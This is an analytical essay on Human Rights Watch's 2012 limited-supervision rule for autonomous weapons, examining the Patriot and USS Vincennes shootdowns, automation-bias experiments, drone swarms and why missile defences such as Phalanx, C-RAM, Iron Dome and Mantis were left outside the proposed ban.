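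Thurnher nevertheless advised commanders to take precautions. He wanted every lethal autonomous robot to have some kind of human override, so that a commander could shut it down or recall it immediately. He also wanted commanders to set conditions under which a robot would have to request guidance before attacking, such as when it estimated that civilian harm would exceed a preset limit. The person who answered would need a very clear picture of the robot's situation. Thurnher warned that this oversight would not be effective if the human were "merely a rubber stamp to approve an engagement".

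This supports step 2 of the argument, because a lawyer who wanted armies to use these weapons agreed that a human can be present and have formal authority over an attack but still provide no real oversight. Human Rights Watch could therefore say that campaigners were not the only people with this worry.

However, the footnote supports only part of the argument. Thurnher's warning comes just after his passage on robots that must seek guidance, so he was describing a person who approves an attack, whereas the page 2 rule is about a person who can veto one. The two failures are similar, but a rubber stamp is a failure of human command, and the 2012 definitions use human command to define in-the-loop weapons.

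Thurnher also differed from Human Rights Watch in treating poor oversight as a reason for better procedures and faster support for decision-makers, not as a reason for states to prohibit a weapon. In his scheme, the robot could attack without human approval as long as it stayed within its limits, so approval was an extra precaution for difficult cases. Human Rights Watch thought that protecting civilians required human judgement in every attack. Thurnher's article therefore supports its view of what counts as poor supervision but not its view of how the law should respond.

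### The missing threshold

Human Rights Watch did not say how many seconds a supervisor needs, how many aircraft one person may oversee or what share of attacks the supervisor must properly check. A company designing the 40-aircraft system could not tell from pages 2, 46 and 47 whether the treaty would forbid it. Two governments could agree to the same treaty wording and then classify the same weapon differently, each in its own favor.

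The Pentagon's directive of 21 November 2012, issued two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, defined autonomous weapons by capability and expressly included supervised weapons with an override, so officials did not have to judge how good the supervision was. According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, the Pentagon's 2023 directive closely follows the earlier one.

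The Pentagon was writing rules for weapons it might want to use, so a broad definition had few drawbacks for it. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban. Its limited-supervision rule left supervised missile defenses alone without letting an army evade the ban by assigning one soldier to watch forty screens, but it also left the boundary uncertain.

Its supporters can also reply that the laws of war already use standards without numerical thresholds, such as proportionality, which armies still manage to apply to clear cases. Some cases of supervision are clear too. A supervisor with half a second to stop an attack can't judge it, while one with ten minutes, a good picture and nothing else to do usually can. A 2012 report could reasonably identify the problem and leave the details to the states that would negotiate the treaty. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook later proposed a test of human control based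 on time, geography and discernment.

This reply is only partly convincing. A commander judges whether one attack is proportionate, using the facts of that attack. A ban on development and production applies years earlier, when engineers are still choosing how long the weapon will wait before it fires. They need to know in advance which weapons the ban covers, and "further study" leaves that undecided.

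### A bad weapon or bad working conditions?

In the worked example, the same aircraft can pass the test over an empty sea and fail it over a city, which suggests that the fault lies in how an army uses it. Schmitt and Thurnher distinguished weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, from lawful weapons used unlawfully, such as a rifle fired at a prisoner. They accused Human Rights Watch of confusing the two throughout the report.

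Their main example was the Scud, an inaccurate missile that Iraq launched during the Gulf War of 1990–91. They argued that a Scud could be lawful against troops in open desert but not against a city, where it could not reliably hit military targets. By the same reasoning, they concluded that even an autonomous weapon wholly unable to tell a civilian from a soldier could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert. On this view, having one operator for 40 aircraft over a city is a staffing problem, and the remedy is to add operators or fly fewer aircraft.

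American policy already addresses some of the relevant conditions. Schmitt and Thurnher quote the 2012 directive's requirements for controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive also requires the services to train operators and periodically review that training. Better controls could cut the 30-second check to 20 seconds, and training could make operators less trusting of the software.

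However, some failures of supervision are built into the weapon's design. If a gun always fires three seconds after it detects someone, better staffing can't give the soldier supervising it five seconds to intervene. The limited-supervision rule works best for weapons like this because an engineer can measure the delay before the army buys the gun.

Workload is a harder case because it changes from day to day, but it isn't random either, since armies want autonomy largely so that fewer people can run more machines. Thurnher wrote that a single remotely piloted aircraft needs scores of people and that tighter budgets would push armies toward systems with fewer human supervisors. He expected future battles to move too fast for human controllers to direct drones against enemy actions. He also repeated a forecast of infantry units with 150 soldiers and 2,000 robots, which is about 13 robots per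 soldier even if the soldiers do nothing but supervise. Armies would therefore often be buying these weapons for the same conditions that make supervision fail, and it is fair to judge a weapon by how its buyers plan to use it.

Even so, banning the weapon is too broad a response to operator overload, because it would forbid the 40-aircraft system even over the empty sea, where one operator can check everything. Limiting how many attacks one person may supervise in an hour would address the danger more directly. An army could break that limit during a war, but it could also break limits on how it uses Scuds and rifles.

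### Operators who approve everything

The reasoning behind the rule may also apply to in-the-loop weapons. Suppose the 40 aircraft can't attack without a command, but the operator presses "approve" every 15 seconds without really looking. The 2012 definitions would class this as an in-the-loop weapon, even though the human protects nobody. If useless supervision is enough to make a weapon fully autonomous, useless approval should be too, and Thurnher's remark about the rubber stamp fits this operator exactly. But Human Rights Watch's page 2 rule mentions only weapons that allow a human on the loop.

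One good reply is that an in-the-loop weapon does not attack when the operator does nothing. If an operator can properly check only 120 of 240 proposed attacks, and approves none without a check, the other 120 do not happen. The army loses some targets, but no civilian dies because the operator was busy. With an on-the-loop weapon, the 120 unchecked attacks go ahead. Requiring a command therefore protects people even when the operator has too much to do, which gives Human Rights Watch a reason to treat on-the-loop weapons with more suspicion.

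That protection lasts only as long as the operator is willing to let attacks lapse. A commander who wants all 240 attacks carried out may order the operator to keep up, and a nervous operator with friendly troops under fire may rush without being ordered to. In either case, the operator could skip the proper check, which takes thirty seconds, and just press "approve", which takes one.

Human Rights Watch could instead accept the objection and extend the rule to weapons whose operators approve every target without looking. Its later *Advancing the Debate* (2014) leaves room for this, since it describes fully autonomous weapons as able to select and fire on targets "without meaningful human involvement". Such an operator is involved, but hardly in a meaningful way. The extension is consistent, but it would make the three categories much less useful, because an inspector who knew that a weapon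 needed a human command would still have to find out what the operator saw, how long they had to decide, and how often they refused in order to classify it.

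## Can a human supervisor stop a fast weapon or oversee a swarm?

Human Rights Watch based the limited-supervision rule on the claim that a supervisor might have too little time to stop an attack, trust the computer too readily, or have too many aircraft to watch. Evidence on the first two problems comes from air defenses that can fire almost by themselves. Armies and navies have used these systems for decades, and crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft with them.

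### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches missiles at them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes: semi-automatic, in which the system fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Under the 2012 definitions, changing from semi-automatic to automatic mode therefore changes the Patriot from an in-the-loop weapon to an on-the-loop one. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

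John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. He writes that engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the radar picture is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. The Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance against using automatic mode. That guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scuds, which came in too fast for a person to take part in each step.

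In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer misclassified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. They had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

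A minute was enough time to press a button, but the crew had little reason to hold back. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic query, probably because the equipment that should have replied had lost power without the airmen knowing. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, so a jet descending to land could meet them. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery and could not see which aircraft were flying where across the wider area. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

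The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew must have thought that waiting could get them killed. Time is a harder problem here than it was with the sentry gun and the fishing rod, where the army could simply make the gun wait longer. A crew that believes a missile is coming at them has to decide before it arrives.

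In the British account, the crew launched the missile, while Hawley attributes both of that year's shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. If the crew did give the order, the Tornado shootdown was a failure of human command and did not involve an override. In either case, the crew accepted the computer's incorrect label.

The second shootdown is closer to what Human Rights Watch had in mind. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. About a week later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher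 fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to intercept, its missile homed in on a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. He thinks the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure, and he doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F-18. The missile could have been aborted throughout, but nobody realized in time that there was a reason to do so.

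### How often was the Patriot wrong?

In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The panel counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

The Patriots engaged only 11 targets in all, and two of them were friendly aircraft. That is roughly one in five, though 11 engagements are too few to give a dependable rate. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so there was about one shootdown for every 20,000 sorties. A crew could watch friendly jets come and go for weeks without a problem. They would have learned to trust the system from that everyday experience, but learned very little about the rare moments when their judgement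 mattered.

Operators also struggle to stay ready for those moments. Hawley quotes an email in which Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at this kind of work because they lose concentration when nothing happens and lose track of the situation when the machine does most of the work. They then need time to catch up before they can intervene sensibly. He calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

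That is almost the limited-supervision rule, and it comes from someone who worked for the US Army and does not oppose highly automated air defenses. Hawley isn't neutral, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode and felt ignored. But he wrote the warning in 1992, 11 years before the shootdowns, so it is better evidence than an explanation devised afterwards.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more of the blame on how the Army bought the system. Raytheon, the contractor, put off most testing with operators until the design was nearly complete and changing it was difficult and expensive. The system for telling friends from enemies had already performed badly in training exercises. After the shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory set up a "Patriot Vigilance Project" to study whether operators were alert enough, but the reviewers warned against blaming them too much. If Ding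 is right, better staffing and more discipline could have fixed only part of the problem, because engineers had decided years earlier what the crew would be able to see and do.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. *Losing Humanity* refers to the case in footnote 37. The case would be a simple example of automation bias only if the ship's computers had been wrong and the crew had believed them.

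In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a reply to the report, Schmitt (2013) draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a man in the loop is no panacea. He writes that the computers correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. He also cites a 1994 case in which American F-15 pilots flew close enough to look at two US Army helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

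The official record supports Schmitt on the altitude. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, wrote that the sensor data from Aegis, the ship's combat system, were accurate. Captain Will Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crew member reported that it was descending, and three others agreed, though perhaps not independently. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, with the airliner above 13,000 feet.

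The chairman doubted that the false altitude was decisive. Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the aircraft had taken off from an airfield that Iran's military also used, was heading for his ship and did not answer his warnings. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat. The chairman was publicly defending a captain and a navy, and he placed the main responsibility on Iran, so his view that Rogers acted reasonably deserves some caution. His timings are more useful, and they show how little time there was to correct a mistake.

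The crew had also labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter. A sailor had picked up a military identification code, possibly from another aircraft, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airfield after the airliner moved away from it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. According to the chairman's review, however, Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, and its sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14.

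Schmitt's version is also incomplete because accurate data help little if a crew can't read them quickly. The Aegis displays showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To find out, operators had to compare readings from different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Ding reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had pushed for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s and ended up screaming at his boss about it. After the shootdown, the chairman recommended considering a display that would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

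The software may have misled the crew more directly. In one reconstruction that Ding describes, Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and attached its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. A sailor who looked up the altitude under the old number would have received the Navy aircraft's altitude. This is unproven, and Ding gives a competing explanation, that sailors misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude.

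The captain of the Vincennes himself decided to fire, so the incident is a poor example of a supervisor failing to stop a machine. In the terms of *Losing Humanity*, it was a failure of human command. That weakens the report's case more than a failed override would, because requiring a person to give the order did not save the 290 people on the airliner. The incident also doesn't show that a machine would have done better alone. The chairman wrote that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". A computer with orders to fire on hostile aircraft might have fired as well.

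### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers need experiments, not just accident reports, to measure how common automation bias is, because nobody investigates the cases in which an operator correctly ignores the computer. The experiments are limited, though, because participants know that no lives are at stake.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten aircraft, one at a time for 7 or 10 seconds, and had to say whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right or wrong.

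How often people changed their answers after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that those with the least background switched 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a modest background and fell to 16% among those with the most. They interpret this pattern as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects it. People also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they had less time or could see less of the aircraft.

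These figures measure reliance, which may be sensible, and they count switching to correct advice the same as switching to wrong advice. In five practice rounds with no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by following a computer's advice. An air defense operator is supposed to know more than that, so the results apply more to the general public than to soldiers.

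In May 2025 the same two researchers and Laura Resnick Samotin ran the experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could find the right answer by checking the picture against a guide. Kahn and colleagues estimated that in these rounds the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and AI background.

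Those rates probably make people look more resistant to bad advice than they were. The number of rounds in the analysis suggests that it includes cases where a participant's first answer was already wrong and matched the bad advice, so the advice could not have changed it. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If they did about as well in the real rounds, wrong advice overturned roughly one in nine of the cadets' correct answers and one in three of the public's. The researchers did not report these rough estimates, but they are more relevant to controlling a weapon because they reflect how often a person who would have been right lets the computer change their mind.

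Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains the cadets' better results. It may, but West Point also selects its students, and the cadets were much better at recognizing the aircraft to begin with. They also took the test three years after the public did, when far more people had used AI, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets the researchers contacted took part. One result fits the training explanation. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way (8.5% against 4.6%), and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The young civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

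The experiment is also easier than real supervision in several ways. The cadets had to act to accept bad advice, whereas the supervisor of an on-the-loop weapon accepts a bad attack by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure that kind of error. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to reproduce Vane's 23 hours of boredom. The advice was wrong about as often as it was right, while an army would only field software that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Supervisors may therefore become less likely to catch the remaining mistakes as targeting software improves.

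Still, the cadets rejected most of the wrong advice. Automation bias weakens a human check without eliminating it, and the size of the effect varies from person to person.

### One person and a hundred robots

Human Rights Watch doubted that one operator could oversee a swarm, using an example based on a flight test of two drones. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later pursued much larger swarms in a program called OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) gives the program's goal as launching 250 air and ground vehicles from a limited space.

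Another team in the program tested its system at five urban training ranges over four years. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how the team learned to field large swarms consistently by giving them objectives for a whole mission. In the next-to-last field experiment, the team wanted to learn whether one operator could command more than 150 autonomous vehicles in tactical maneuvers.

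If "oversee" means telling the vehicles where to go, the doubts of 2012 look dated. Software can turn one instruction into routes for a hundred machines, much as the control systems specialist Nick Jennings described in 2011. Brown studied difficulties in directing vehicles this way. Most of the aircraft were small multi-rotor drones, their satellite positions were imprecise, and they had to take off close together. Vehicles blocked one another and could not complete the tasks the swarm had assigned them. Brown looked for settings that would reduce the congestion without making the launch less safe.

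None of that involves deciding whether a person in a doorway is a fighter, and checking targets is what takes up an operator's time. Horowitz and Kahn allowed ten seconds for an easy picture of an aircraft. Even at that rate, an operator would need 25 minutes without a break to look at one target from each of 150 drones. Many of the targets would have moved by then, and ten seconds is far too little time to estimate how many civilians are inside a building.

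The loss of the F-18 also shows how commanding a group can go wrong. The officer at battalion headquarters was directing several Patriot batteries at once. The order to get ready was reasonable as an instruction about launchers, but its effect depended on each battery's mode. An operator directing 150 vehicles would have many more settings to keep in mind, and an order to move could in effect authorize an attack if some vehicles were set to fire at whatever they found.

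Newer software creates a similar workload without any swarm. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces find and identify targets. Before 2026, one Army corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, it helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Commanders still made the decisions, but a person who approves targets much faster may check each one less carefully, and these figures don't measure that.

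The claim about swarms is therefore strongest when it rests on arithmetic. The OFFSET work makes it more likely that one person can direct a large swarm, but it gives no reason to think that the same person can judge each attack.

### Where the claims hold

The claim that a supervisor may have too little time is strongest for ballistic missile defense. Hawley, who does not want to ban these systems, says that such engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to participate directly. He adds that in a mass attack, operators who insist on close control could be overwhelmed and let missiles through. For slower targets, the claim depends on what the crew knows. Nearly five minutes was not enough on the Vincennes, but a minute could have been enough to save the Tornado if the battery had been connected to its headquarters and the Army had taught the crew to question the system.

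The American response to the Patriot shootdowns also shows a risk of giving people more control, which is that approval to fire may come too late. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and required its own specific approval for every shot. In effect, this put a human back in the loop. No Patriot shot down another friendly aircraft in that war, but no more ballistic missiles arrived either, so nobody found out whether approval would have come in time. Hawley thinks it often would not have, yet similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

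Human Rights Watch was right that people tend toward automation bias, though newer evidence from West Point suggests that the tendency need not be overwhelming. It is unclear whether armies will provide the conditions for resisting it. After 2003 the US Army began teaching Patriot crews to query the system's classifications and added incidents like the shootdowns to their training. But it did not make the training much longer, and it kept moving people to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley reports that in later tests of Patriot software, crews still made the same kinds of mistake, especially when the test departed from the script. A Patriot may therefore be properly supervised while its crew is experienced and well informed, but may no longer be once that crew rotates out.

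## Why were automatic missile defences left outside the ban?

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic put guns that protect a ship or a base at close range, along with similar missile systems, in a separate class called automatic weapons defense systems. They later said that they had not meant to ban these systems. The guns nevertheless seem to be obvious cases of supervision too limited to matter, because their operators have a few seconds at most to decide, while the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute.

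"Losing Humanity" described automatic missile defences as systems that sense an incoming munition, such as a missile or rocket, and respond automatically to stop it. People, if involved at all, had seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

### Four systems and their operators

Phalanx, which the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, is a radar-guided gun for shooting down missiles about to hit the ship. The system searches for approaching objects, evaluates and tracks them, aims the gun, fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, and checks whether it has destroyed the target. The Navy wrote that Phalanx could do all of this "autonomously", a word that Human Rights Watch quoted but did not adopt. Phalanx can also fire at threatening aircraft, and newer models can fire at helicopters and small gunboats, which usually have people aboard.

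Human Rights Watch did not describe what a Phalanx operator does. *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by law professors Anderson and Waxman, lists the Phalanx with the Patriot and Iron Dome as a system that a human can override.

C-RAM (Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar) is a land-based version of Phalanx that the United States first sent to bases in Iraq in 2005. A gun suits this job because, as Norsk Luftvern's *Gun-Based Air Defense Systems* (2025) points out, missiles can be far too expensive to use against small, cheap projectiles. By 2012, 22 C-RAM systems had reportedly made more than 100 interceptions and warned troops more than 2,000 times.

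Accounts of the C-RAM operator's role differ. A US Army publication stated that the operator certifies the target, which sounds as if a human gives the command. P. W. Singer, a robotic warfare specialist, wrote that the operator had only a veto, with half a second to use it, and that few were willing to challenge the machine. Human Rights Watch leaned toward Singer's view, remarking that any certification would have to be almost instantaneous.

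Singer's figure may be rough. In Brookings' *In the Loop?*, he wrote that the Patriot crews of 2003 had only a few seconds to decide, whereas the British inquiry into the Tornado gave a minute. But the exact figure hardly matters if it is anywhere near half a second, because in that time a person can do little more than notice an alarm and press a button.

Israel's Iron Dome fires interceptor missiles at short-range rockets and artillery shells, which its radar can identify up to 70 kilometers away. A split second after detecting one, the system recommends a response to an operator, who must decide immediately whether to give the command to fire. By this description, Iron Dome is an in-the-loop weapon, since it fires only on the operator's command. Anderson and Waxman instead treat it as a system that a human can override, which would make it an on-the-loop weapon that fires unless the operator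 stops it.

Germany designed Mantis, whose "A" stands for "Automatic", to protect its bases in Afghanistan. It can open fire with six 35mm guns, at 1,000 rounds a minute, within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometers away. Human Rights Watch quoted a description of the system's automatic detection and engagement, "which the operator only has to monitor", but could not find out whether the operator could also stop the guns.

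### Why they seem to meet the limited-supervision rule

Singer's description of C-RAM closely matches Human Rights Watch's first example of inadequate supervision, in which a human has too little time to override the computer. Human Rights Watch had quoted him in its discussion of missile defenses, then warned about automation bias.

Mantis might count as out of the loop even without the limited-supervision rule, because the basic definition covers it if its operator could watch but not intervene. Iron Dome is harder to classify. The page 2 rule doesn't cover a weapon that waits for a command, but the broader wording of the recommendation still could, because an operator who has only an instant to approve an attack is hardly involved in the targeting.

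An army can't solve this problem by making the weapon wait, as it could with the sentry gun. Suppose a rocket flies at 300 meters a second and Mantis detects it three kilometers away, ten seconds before it lands. If Mantis takes 4.5 seconds to open fire, it has 5.5 seconds left to hit the rocket. If it also had to wait five seconds for a soldier to check the picture, the rocket would be 150 meters from the base when the guns fired.

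If a sentry gun waits for a command that never comes, the person at the fence lives, but if C-RAM waits, the mortar shell lands on people asleep in the barracks. Banning automatic defences like C-RAM because nobody could supervise them properly would therefore lead to deaths, possibly including those of civilians in the towns that Iron Dome defends. This explains why Human Rights Watch would want to exempt them, but it still had to justify the exemption in its definitions.

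### Automatic or autonomous

Human Rights Watch said in 2012 that these missile defences "technically" fall short of full autonomy and "can better be classified as automatic". It took the distinction from an article that Noel Sharkey, the report's technical reviewer, had published the year before. Sharkey called a robot automatic if it works through a fixed series of programmed steps in a structured environment, as a robot arm does when it paints a car. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it works in an open, unstructured environment and uses its sensors to adjust its movements.

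The painting arm can be simple because engineers control the paint shop. Every car arrives in the same place and a fence keeps people away, so the arm doesn't have to distinguish a car door from a mechanic.

C-RAM resembles the factory arm in that it stays in one place and does one job, and very few other things fall toward a base the way a mortar shell does. But nobody controls the sky over a base as tightly as a factory controls its paint shop, and helicopters come and go. Phalanx resembles the arm even less. It uses radar to keep adjusting its aim, the kind of behavior Sharkey classed as autonomous, and its ship may sail under airliner routes, as the Vincennes did. The structured element in both systems is mostly the target, which engineers can define in advance.

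Others have distinguished automatic from autonomous weapons in ways that suit missile defences better. One speaker at an expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross in March 2014 said that automatic systems follow fixed rules to carry out a specific task, while autonomous systems reason with probabilities to decide if, when and how to act (*Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2014). The speaker expected future military systems to mix the two. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, reserves "autonomous" for weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why.

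In both versions, the difference is predictability. A C-RAM crew can say in advance that the gun will fire at anything falling toward the base. Nobody could say as exactly what a robot would attack if it had to identify fighters in a market by their behavior.

Predictable weapons can still be terrible for civilians. A landmine predictably explodes under whoever steps on it, including civilians. The South Korean SGR-1 is an even harder case for Human Rights Watch. If it really had an automatic mode, it would have applied one fixed rule (treat every human as an enemy) from one fixed position to a strip of land where nobody was supposed to be. That setting resembles Sharkey's paint shop more than the air around a warship does. If being automatic were enough to exempt a weapon from the ban, a gun that shot people on sight might be exempt.

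Human Rights Watch also did not specify in its 2012 definitions which of its two tests takes priority when a weapon meets both, as C-RAM arguably does. The limited-supervision rule depends on what the human can do, while the automatic label depends on how and where the machine works.

### The exchange with Benjamin Wittes

Critics noticed the difficulty within two weeks. Benjamin Wittes edited Lawfare, a website about law and national security. On 1 December, Wittes (2012) argued in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans* that a ban on all automated firing would forbid some machines that might protect civilians better than people could. He suggested that the human in a system like Iron Dome might only slow it down, and that it might save more civilians if left unsupervised. He also imagined an underwater weapon that hunted enemy submarines by itself. He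 thought the risk to civilians would be near zero because so few civilian submarines look like military ones.

In a reply published on 6 December in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Lethal Autonomous Systems* (Wittes, 2012), Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch wrote that his organization had "not argued for banning automated systems designed to fire on unmanned objects", such as incoming missiles. He said the debate was about whether robots should decide to launch attacks that kill people.

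Malinowski treated the submarine differently. He wanted a human to approve the torpedo launch, because a malfunction or malicious software might sink a civilian vessel. A submarine is a machine, like a missile, but it has a crew. He therefore seems to have been separating empty objects from occupied ones, which is a stricter test than separating equipment from people.

Wittes welcomed the statement about missiles but found it hard to reconcile with what Human Rights Watch had published. He quoted the recommendation on pages 46 and 47, including the example of the human who can't override in time. He also quoted pages 12 and 13, where "Losing Humanity" says automatic defenses "warrant further study" and questions how well people supervise them. If Human Rights Watch had no objection to purely defensive systems, he added, Malinowski should probably tell the people who wrote the report.

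Wittes was right that the recommendation contains no exception for missile defenses, but his quotation from page 12 leaves out the paragraph just before it. There, Human Rights Watch classified these systems as automatic and said that they fell short of full autonomy, which is the nearest thing in the report to an exemption. Malinowski didn't mention that paragraph either. He defended the exclusion based on what the weapons shoot at, whereas Docherty and her co-authors had relied mainly on how the weapons work.

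Human Rights Watch's reasons for the ban fit Malinowski's defense better than its own label does. It wanted humans to make firing decisions because they can interpret a target's actions, judge complex situations and show mercy. A mortar shell has no intentions to interpret, and there is no reason to show it mercy. The recommendation also refers to weapons that choose to use "lethal force", which is an odd term for shooting down a rocket. A sympathetic reader could infer an exception from this, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty would want the exception in writing.

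In January, Wittes (2013) published another reply in *Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots*. In it, Malinowski accepted that fully autonomous robots might lawfully use force against "things" like incoming missiles and, in some cases, even against people. He still preferred a ban with a simple rule to detailed regulation. His concession was reasonable, but it changed the argument for exempting missile defenses. In 2012 Human Rights Watch had left them out of the ban by denying that they were fully autonomous.

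### The briefing paper of April 2013

Human Rights Watch and the clinic gave a more formal answer in April 2013, in their review of the Pentagon's new directive. The Pentagon limited what it called human-supervised autonomous weapon systems to local defense against attacks that were urgent or came in overwhelming numbers, and did not let them select humans as targets. Human Rights Watch considered weapons used this way comparable to the weapons it classed as automatic defense systems, such as Phalanx, C-RAM and Iron Dome. It wrote that it and the clinic did not envision such weapons falling under the definition of fully autonomous weapons, or therefore under the prohibition.

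The briefing paper used both earlier arguments. It described the systems as defensive weapons against "materiel targets", meaning equipment, which is close to Malinowski's position. It then repeated Sharkey's distinction and concluded that automatic systems did not appear to raise the same concerns as fully autonomous weapons, which operate more freely in less structured environments and are therefore harder to control.

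This made Human Rights Watch's intention clear, but its argument was still weak. In November it had said that the systems warranted further study. Five months later it excluded them from the ban without citing any new study. It also did not return to Singer's point that an operator has only half a second to override the system, to automation bias, or to the danger that shrapnel from a successful interception might kill civilians below.

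Read literally, the sentence exempts all human-supervised autonomous weapons, which the same paper equates with on-the-loop weapons. That would cancel the limited-supervision rule, which the paper restates a few paragraphs earlier. Human Rights Watch presumably meant to exempt only supervised weapons that stay within the Pentagon's limits.

Elsewhere in the paper, Human Rights Watch warned that even weapons restricted to attacking equipment could cause unforeseeable harm to civilians, because fights between robots are inherently unpredictable. This concern matters little when the target is a mortar shell, which can't react to being shot at, but more when it is a drone that can dodge or shoot back.

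### Comparing the three tests

By April 2013 Human Rights Watch and Malinowski had used or implied three tests for whether a weapon should be banned. The table applies each test to the four systems, with two rows for Phalanx because its targets differ so much.

| System | Can the human judge each shot? | Is the environment structured? | Is the target an empty object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx against missiles | Probably not, with seconds at most | Partly, because missiles are distinctive but the ship moves and may share the sky with airliners | Yes |
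| Phalanx against aircraft, helicopters and gunboats | Sometimes, if the target is slow enough | No, because civilian craft can look similar | Usually not |
| C-RAM | No, if Singer's half second is roughly right | Mostly, because the base is fixed and falling shells are distinctive, though friendly aircraft fly nearby | Yes |
| Iron Dome | Doubtful, though the operator may have to give a command | Partly, because the launcher is fixed but interceptions may happen over towns | Yes |
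| Mantis | Unknown, because it may have no override | Mostly, for the same reasons as C-RAM | Yes |

The three tests conflict most clearly over C-RAM. The supervision test puts it inside the ban, while the target and environment tests point toward leaving it out. Human Rights Watch followed those two, but it never said that a safe target or a structured environment could make up for poor supervision.

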